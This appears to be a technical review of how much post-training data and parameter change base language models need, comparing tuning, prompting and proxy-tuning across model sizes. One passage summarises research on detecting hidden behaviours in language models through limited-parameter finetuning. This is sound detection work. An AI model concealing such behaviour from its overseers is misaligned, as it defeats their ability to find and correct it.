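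This makes task complexity an imperfect guide to the number of examples needed. A stronger base model predicts the training text better, so the same 1,000 examples take fewer bits to encode and the measured complexity can fall. The program's length also leaves out any data used to find the program. For IFEval, the test of checkable constraints, the LoRA programs contained only the adapter, not the 37,000 examples used to train it.

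When Olmo 3 7B, an open model, was tuned from random parameters, its best IFEval score was 26.6%, compared with 68.5% when tuning started from the pretrained ones. Reaching 68.5% took a program of about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes. At 100,000 bits, scores were still far below that. If a compressed answer averages 1,000 bits, 100,000 bits can hold 100 answers and 25 million can hold 25,000. This suggests that a few hundred examples don't bring out everything a base model can do, although they may bring out a good deal.

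For school mathematics, the smaller SmolLM3 3B reached its best score only with a 6.2-gigabyte program, which is about the size of the model and so in effect a complete retuned copy. The true complexity is probably much lower, because a program could instead store the training data, which the team estimates at about 4 megabytes, and repeat the tuning.

After the developers' own post-training (all the tuning that turns a base model into an assistant), programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training reduces the necessary program to less than a kilobyte. That size excludes the changes already made by post-training, which used 37.5 billion tokens for SmolLM3 and 45 billion for Olmo 3 and covered many skills, including practice for both of these tests.

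The study's comparison by size is limited because it tested only SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B, and only the two Olmo models belong to the same family. In mathematics, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.2% with a program of 4,358 bits, most of them taken up by the script itself. The 7-billion-parameter model's best score was 67.6%, which took about 5 million bits, more than a thousand times as many. On IFEval, all three models reached their best scores with programs slightly longer than 10 million bits, but those scores differed, so the similar lengths don't show that size made no difference. The comparison before and after post-training left out the 32-billion-parameter model.

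### Small changes that are hard to find

The training method can determine whether a small change is enough. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a version of LoRA that can train as few as one parameter. Training 13 parameters (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning brought a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters to 91% on school mathematics. SFT needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

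SFT may need a larger adjustment than reinforcement learning because it trains the model to reproduce every word of a written solution, including details that don't affect whether the answer is right, while reinforcement learning can reward any solution that ends in the correct answer. If so, the size of the adjustment reflects the training method as much as the base model.

Such small changes also make the theoretical guarantees more useful. The formula that gave 56 points for RoBERTa gives about 10 when 13 numbers are trained on 7,500 mathematics problems, provided the problems were not in the pretraining text. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA because ordinary LoRA trains too many numbers to give an informative limit.

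Another approach measures how much information a model absorbs from its tuning data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) adds up the bits needed to encode each new batch of examples using the model as trained so far, then subtracts the bits needed to encode all the data using the final model. If the examples take 5,000 bits during training and 4,200 with the final model, the model has absorbed 800 bits.

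This could help distinguish bringing out an ability from teaching one. Testing the untuned model can't do that, because the model can get the same score whether the ability is hidden or missing. If a few examples bring out an existing ability, the model soon predicts the remaining examples almost as well as it ever will, so the total stays small.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) looks for hidden behaviour by training only a random fraction of a model's parameters. Its main measure is the ratio of the resulting score to the score from training all the parameters. It also compares each model with others of similar size that are thought to lack the behaviour, because a high ratio could otherwise mean only that the behaviour is easy for any model of that size to learn.

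### Prompting the base model

A written prompt changes no parameters. Askell and colleagues wrote 14 conversations between a person and a helpful, polite and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in total, and placed them before each new request. Their models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters and were all trained on 400 billion tokens, so the comparison isolates the effect of size better than most.

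The team tested the models on about 200 pairs of answers, where the model had to favour the more helpful, honest or harmless one. The prompt raised accuracy and made it improve more steeply with model size. The prompt also reduced toxic text. When the models were continuing toxic text, the reduction grew with size, and the larger effects appeared at around 12 billion parameters. None of the 14 conversations in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, so the larger models seem to have inferred more from the same examples.

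People's ratings of the prompted models rose steadily from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, then barely changed at 52 billion. Askell and colleagues suspect that hurried raters missed the difference between the two largest models. On coding problems, the prompt lowered the small models' scores but raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models.

Askell and colleagues also found that a very small set of examples can work better as a prompt than as tuning data. If a prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, the model predicts 64 next. Tuning on the same list makes the model assign a higher probability to such lists, but doesn't make it continue from 63. Similarly, a model given fourteen conversations in its prompt continues the text as a conversation with an assistant.

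Two years later, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, got good results with a much shorter prompt. Their method, URIAL, uses general instructions and three example answers, 1,011 tokens altogether. They tested it on 1,000 requests, with OpenAI models scoring the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. These are the average scores for Llama 2:

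| Version | 7B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with a simple template | 2.90 | 3.33 |
| Base model with URIAL | 4.33 | 4.74 |
| Meta's tuned chat model | 4.47 | 4.67 |

URIAL added about 1.4 points at both sizes. This brought the large base model level with its tuned version or slightly above it, but the small one still scored below its tuned version. Most of that gap was in safety, where the small model scored 4.29 and its tuned version 5.00. With eight examples in the prompt, the small model's safety score rose to 4.97, though its other scores fell slightly. The large model scored 4.62 with one example, so it may need fewer examples than the small one, but Lin and colleagues do not report the small model's score with one.

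The base model's strength mattered as well as its size. Mistral 7B, a stronger base model than Llama 2 7B, scored 4.63 with URIAL, higher than its tuned version's 4.44. The scores may overstate URIAL's performance, because its example answers imitate ChatGPT's structured style and OpenAI's models judged the responses.

Lin and colleagues also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B token by token. Given the chat model's answer so far, the base model's most likely next token matched the chat model's choice 78% of the time, and that choice was among the base model's top three 92% of the time. Most of the larger differences were in words of style or caution, such as "However" and "Remember". This comparison understates the effect of tuning, because the base model is continuing an answer whose direction the chat model has already set.

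*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) later tested URIAL on more base models, with less favourable results. On the first question of a conversation, base models with URIAL came close to their official tuned versions, but only Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, both from the original experiment, matched them. The prompted models did much worse on the follow-up question, perhaps because URIAL's examples contain no follow-ups.

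### Adding a small model's change to a large model

If tuning makes a similar change to models of different sizes, a large base model could borrow the change from a small one. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, tried this with a method they call *emulated fine-tuning*. For each possible next token, they calculated

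p(token) ∝ p_large base × p_small tuned / p_small base

and rescaled the results to add up to 1. The ratio of the two small models' probabilities captures what tuning changed. DPO's implied reward uses the same kind of ratio.

Suppose someone asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Mitchell and colleagues use this question as an example, but the probabilities here are invented.

| Next token | Large base | Small base | Small tuned | Ratio | Combined |
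|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.82 |
| Beijing | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.10 |
| 1955 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

For Paris, the calculation is 0.40 × 0.45 / 0.20 = 0.90, which becomes 0.82 after rescaling. Combining the two models gives the correct answer because the small tuned model gives a place instead of a year but doesn't single out the right city, while the large base model favours the right city but is more likely to give the year.

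Mitchell and colleagues combined small and large models from the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. Adding a small model's fine-tuning change to a large base model mainly improved factual accuracy. This gave nearly 70% of the factuality gain from replacing the small tuned model with the large tuned one. Adding a large model's fine-tuning change to a small base model mainly improved helpfulness.

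A large base model seems to supply most of the facts, while tuning a larger model produces a more helpful way of answering. The gain in helpfulness suggests that large models can learn more from tuning than small ones. But Mitchell and colleagues used released chat models, whose tuning may also have differed between sizes. The factuality scores are also uncertain, because GPT-4 and human raters agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained an error, although GPT-4 was right in 77% of the 30 disagreements the researchers checked.

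Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, used an equivalent formula, which they call *proxy-tuning*. They added the change between the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base and chat models to larger Llama 2 base models:

| Model | Win rate on open-ended requests | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 7B chat | 82.5 | 23.0 |
| 13B base | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| 13B base with the 7B change | 83.4 | 26.4 |
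| 13B chat | 87.3 | 32.4 |
| 70B base | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| 70B base with the 7B change | 88.0 | 32.0 |
| 70B chat | 90.4 | 51.8 |

Averaged over five measures, the change borrowed from a small model closed 88% of the gap between the 70-billion-parameter base and chat models. This result is less impressive than it seems, because on open-ended requests the 7-billion-parameter chat model alone closed 91% of the gap between the two large models' scores. In mathematics, the borrowed change closed 77% of the gap at 13 billion parameters but only 53% at 70 billion. A small model's change therefore seems to transfer the form of an assistant's answers better than the skill that tuning brings out in a large model.

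Liu and colleagues also tuned models directly on the same 7,500 mathematics problems, which avoids the uncertainty about how developers tuned their chat models. The tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.6. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 53.9 with the small model's change applied and 67.9 when tuned itself. Format can't explain this 14-point gap, because more than 99% of the large model's answers already used the required format with the small model's change. The large model must have learned something from the problems that the small model's change could not supply. On trivia questions, applying the small model's change worked almost as well as direct tuning, scoring 62.7 compared with 63.1.

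On TruthfulQA, the large base model with the small model's change gave truthful answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for Meta's directly tuned 70-billion-parameter chat model. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a large model's parameters can damage some of its knowledge, and that borrowing the small model's change avoids this.

Tuning a small model can also improve a larger base model from a different family. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) took the change that tuning made to the predictions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and added it to those of the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The two families divide text into different tokens, so the method combined their predictions byte by byte. The combination consistently beat both the Llama base model and the small tuned OLMo model, without any tuning of the Llama model.

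## The gap between base and tuned versions in released model families

Many developers publish both base and tuned versions of their models at several sizes, so anyone can measure the gap without training anything. Some of these models have hundreds of billions of parameters, far more than most researchers can afford to tune.

Released model families provide weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because developers want each model to be as good as possible and have little reason to train every size the same way. They change the settings and sometimes the data with size, often train small models on the outputs of large ones, and rarely publish everything they used. If the gap between base and tuned versions shrinks as models grow, any of these differences in training could be the reason.

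Recent base models have already seen some instruction data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes adding instructions and written-out reasoning late in pretraining to prepare the model for tuning. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes using older Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of pretraining text, including instructions and question-answer pairs. The gap between such a base model and its tuned version leaves out what the model learned from these texts, so it probably understates what example answers contribute.

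### Twenty attempts at each problem

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared eight base models, from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, with their tuned versions. The tests included GSM8K, which covers school mathematics, and Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Scores are pass@20, the percentage of problems for which at least one of 20 answers is correct. The GSM8K scores below are for prompts with eight worked examples.

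| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, tuned | Math-500, base | Math-500, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.3 | 85.8 | 75.0 | 78.0 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 93.3 | 90.1 | 72.0 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3 3B | 73.9 | 81.3 | 29.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 93.0 | 96.1 | 85.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 96.2 | 97.4 | 88.8 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 95.4 | 91.5 | 52.6 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 97.1 | 95.8 | 89.8 | 95.2 |
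| Kimi K2 (1T) | 97.9 | 95.8 | 93.8 | 94.2 |

Tuning more than doubled Llama 3 3B's score on Math-500. At 70 billion parameters and above, the base models beat their tuned versions on GSM8K by 1 to 4 points, although the tuned versions kept a small lead on Math-500. Munjal and colleagues conclude that large base models already have much of the reasoning that these tests require.

The gain from tuning seems to depend more on what the base model can already do than on its size, as with the LLaMA and Llama 2 models tuned on the same data. Qwen3 0.6B has a fifth as many parameters as Llama 3 3B, but its base model already scored 75.0, and tuning added only 3 points, much less than Llama 3 3B gained.

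Pass@20 also doesn't measure most of what tuning is for. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^20. A 5% chance per attempt becomes 64%, and 20% becomes 99%. A model that is right 20% of the time therefore scores almost as well as one that is right 90% of the time, though the second is far more useful to someone who asks once.

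A high pass@20 shows that a model can produce a correct answer at least once in twenty tries, but not that it behaves as an assistant. Munjal and colleagues used a small language model to extract the first answer from each of the base model's outputs and ignore everything else, including any new questions the base model went on to write. This is a reasonable way to measure mathematical ability, but it doesn't penalize the rambling that tuning is meant to stop.

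Munjal and colleagues also generated answers differently for the base and tuned models. Each of a base model's twenty answers started with a different token. The tuned models were sampled at a temperature of 0.05. At that setting a model nearly always chooses its most likely token, so each tuned model's twenty answers were probably close to identical. The tuned models also had to give their reasoning and answer in a structured data format.

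These settings probably lowered the tuned scores. Tuned Qwen3 14B scored 78.0 on Math-500 in twenty attempts, the same as the tuned 0.6B model. Yang and colleagues report an ordinary accuracy of 90.0 for the tuned 14B model, even without extended reasoning, which is higher than its base model's score with twenty attempts. Using a second automatic grader also cut the 14B base model's lead from 10.8 points to 0.8 and removed the 8B base model's lead of 12.4 points.

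Without worked examples in the prompt, the tuned Llama 3 70B scored 58.2 on GSM8K, while its base model scored 90.8. Munjal and colleagues infer that tuned models depend on examples to bring out their reasoning. How the models had to answer could matter just as much, since the tuned model solved 91.5% of the problems when it had examples to follow.

Base models also did better in most comparisons on MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations. But the published scores for the SmolLM3 3B and Llama 3 3B base models are identical in six of seven categories, which suggests a copying error. The study's mathematics results are more reliable, and they support the fairly narrow conclusion that tuning adds little to the range of school mathematics problems a large base model can solve at least once.

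### One recipe at three sizes

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) come closer to a controlled comparison in *Tülu 3*. They tuned Llama 3.1 base models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The scores below were measured after SFT and after all three stages, so the differences show what DPO and reinforcement learning added.

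| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (constraints) | 72.8 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (preference) | 12.4 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 51.4 |
| Competition mathematics | 31.5 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 67.3 |

The preference score rose by 21 to 24 points at every size. On constraints and mathematics, the smallest model gained the most.

The 70-billion-parameter model probably gained so little on constraints because the developers had adjusted the preference data to the model size. The 8-billion-parameter model's data included about 20,000 pairs written to teach constraint following, which the larger model's data left out. A ceiling on IFEval can't explain the small gain, because the larger model also improved little on a test with 52 new constraints that Lambert and colleagues wrote. Its score rose only from 26.8 to 27.8, while the smaller model's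 rose from 17.6 to 24.3.

Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT with different random seeds and kept the best run at each size. Across seeds, the average score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6 for the 70-billion-parameter model and from 59.8 to 60.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model, so a difference of a point or two at the larger size could easily be due to chance.

Better SFT data still brought large gains at 70 billion parameters. Replacing the older Tülu 2 data with the Tülu 3 set raised the smaller model's average score by 11.8 points and the larger one's by 9.0. On AlpacaEval 2, the smaller model gained 3.5 points and the larger one 9.0. The new data targeted several of the skills tested, so these figures don't show what more data of the same kind would have added, but they suggest that a large base model can still learn a good deal from SFT.

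Pretraining data can outweigh a tenfold difference in model size. After SFT on the same Tülu 3 data, Llama 3.1 70B scored 53.7 on competition mathematics, while Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, whose pretraining concentrated on mathematics, scored 56.4.

The two sizes of Olmo 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, are harder to compare. Ettinger and colleagues used the same tuning data at both sizes for the versions that answer directly, but different data at each size for the versions that reason before answering. They also searched for good learning rates at each stage. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model improved further with continued reinforcement learning, reaching 93.8 on IFEval, 69.1 on AlpacaEval 2, and 68.1 on IFBench, the harder test of constraints.

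### Seven sizes of Qwen3

Qwen3 covers a wider range of sizes, and Yang and colleagues pretrained every model on about 36 trillion tokens, which removes the usual link between model size and the amount of pretraining text. The first three score columns show results on a corrected version of MMLU, the test of knowledge. The tuned models can answer directly or reason at length first, and the last two columns are for direct answers. Arena-Hard is a preference test judged by a language model.

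| Size | Base, knowledge | Tuned, direct | Tuned, with reasoning | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 51.3 | 44.6 | 55.6 | 54.5 | 6.5 |
| 1.7B | 61.7 | 64.4 | 73.9 | 68.2 | 36.9 |
| 4B | 72.8 | 77.3 | 83.7 | 81.2 | 66.2 |
| 8B | 76.2 | 79.5 | 87.5 | 83.0 | 79.6 |
| 14B | 79.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 | 84.8 | 86.3 |
| 32B | 83.4 | 85.7 | 90.9 | 83.2 | 92.8 |
| 235B | 87.4 | 89.2 | 92.7 | 83.2 | 96.1 |

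With reasoning, the tuned model's gain over its base model fell from 11.3 points at 8 billion parameters to 5.3 at 235 billion. The gain shrank mostly because the larger base model made far fewer errors, which left less room to improve. From 4 billion parameters up, the tuned models made 40% to 48% fewer errors than their base models, with no clear trend by size. Some of this improvement comes from the extra reasoning, which the base models did not have on this test.

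After tuning, the smallest model gained only 4.3 points with reasoning and lost 6.7 when it answered directly. This is consistent with earlier signs that tuning can harm very small models, though the prompts for base and tuned models may have differed.

Above 4 billion parameters, size made almost no difference to IFEval scores, while Arena-Hard scores kept rising. The total gain on Arena-Hard probably grows with size, as it did in the earlier conversation tests.

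A change in tuning can matter more than a change in size. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports that, on a newer version of Arena-Hard, the original Qwen3 models scored 9.5 at 4 billion parameters and 15.5 at 8 billion, while a later release of the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.4.

### Small models taught by large ones

The seven models in the Qwen3 table were trained with two different recipes, so the table does not show how the effect of a single recipe changes with size. Only the 32- and 235-billion-parameter models went through the full four-stage process of SFT and reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues trained the smaller models by *distillation*, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher.

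The student first trained on answers written by larger models. It then wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each next token towards those of one of the two large models. The second stage gives the student much more information than a written answer does, because at each position it learns from the large model's probabilities for about 150,000 possible tokens instead of from one correct token.

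To test whether this was worthwhile, Yang and colleagues continued training an 8-billion-parameter model that had finished the first step. They did this in two ways, using only mathematics and coding problems. AIME is an American mathematics contest with 30 problems a year.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, 64 attempts | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step only | 55.0 | 90.0 | – |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 90.0 | 17,920 |
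| Then matching the teacher | 74.4 | 93.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave a better result than reinforcement learning in a tenth of the computing time. Reinforcement learning made the model right more often without increasing the share of problems it could solve in 64 attempts, an improvement that a measure like pass@20 would miss. Distillation raised that share from 90.0% to 93.3%, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that it widened the range of problems the model could solve, but the difference is only one problem.

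Yang and colleagues cite lower cost and better performance as their reasons for distilling small models from larger ones in the same family, which isn't possible for the largest model. The practice is therefore not proof that small models need more tuning data than large ones. Distillation also makes the data hard to count, because the student benefits indirectly from everything its teacher trained on.

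Distillation affects comparisons between model sizes. If the 8-billion-parameter model had learned by reinforcement learning, as the two largest did, it would presumably have scored lower, and the gap between small and large models would have been wider. Comparisons within released families that use distillation therefore tend to understate how much size helps when all models are trained the same way. The practice has continued. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* credits distillation for the performance of its small models, and *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) tests new forms of it with a 30-billion-parameter teacher and students of 1.7 and 4 billion.

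### Do developers use fewer examples for larger models?

Lambert and colleagues used the same SFT mixture of about 939,000 prompts for their models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For DPO, they used 271,000 preference pairs for the smaller model and 334,000 for the larger, or 23% more.

The 405-billion-parameter model is a partial exception. Lambert and colleagues dropped the school mathematics problems from its reinforcement learning because SFT and DPO had already brought its score close to the maximum. They also dropped the constraint-following data, which had helped little in early runs. They used a lower SFT learning rate than for the 8-billion-parameter model, describing this as a "lighter touch", and ran 75 steps of reinforcement learning, fewer than for the smaller models.

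Training stopped at 75 steps because computing time ran out, not because the model had stopped improving. Its competition mathematics score rose by more than 5 points in the first 25 steps and was still rising at the end. A large model may need no more practice on problems it can already solve but still gain from harder ones.

Developers generally give large models just as much tuning data as small ones. This may be because large models do not need less, or because developers can reuse data for free once someone has collected them and so have no reason to find out how little would be enough.

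The computing costs support the second reading for SFT. Lambert and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs for 50 hours, or 3,200 GPU hours, which would cost $6,400 at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. Even if a tenth of the data would have worked as well, using it would have saved less than $6,000, and finding this out would have required extra training runs, so developers would probably reuse the full dataset whether or not the large model needed it.

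The preference data are more informative, because Lambert and colleagues chose a different mixture for each size. The larger model's set included 83,000 pairs built on real users' prompts that the smaller model's set left out. In tests at 8 billion parameters, adding such pairs to a similar mixture had slightly lowered the average score. Replacing UltraFeedback, an older public dataset, with the best new mixture improved the larger model by 3.3 points and the smaller one by 1.8. Lambert and colleagues suspect that the larger model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's answers came from models weaker than the 70-billion-parameter one. These differences are small, but they suggest that a large model can still benefit from more preference data if the answers are good enough.

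Qwen3 offers some evidence to the contrary. Yang and colleagues deliberately kept the first SFT stage of their large models small, then used only 3,995 problems for reinforcement learning on reasoning. Over 170 training steps, the 235-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1 to 85.1. A few thousand problems were evidently enough for a large improvement, but the model could attempt each one many times, and they do not report the same training on a small model that had no teacher.
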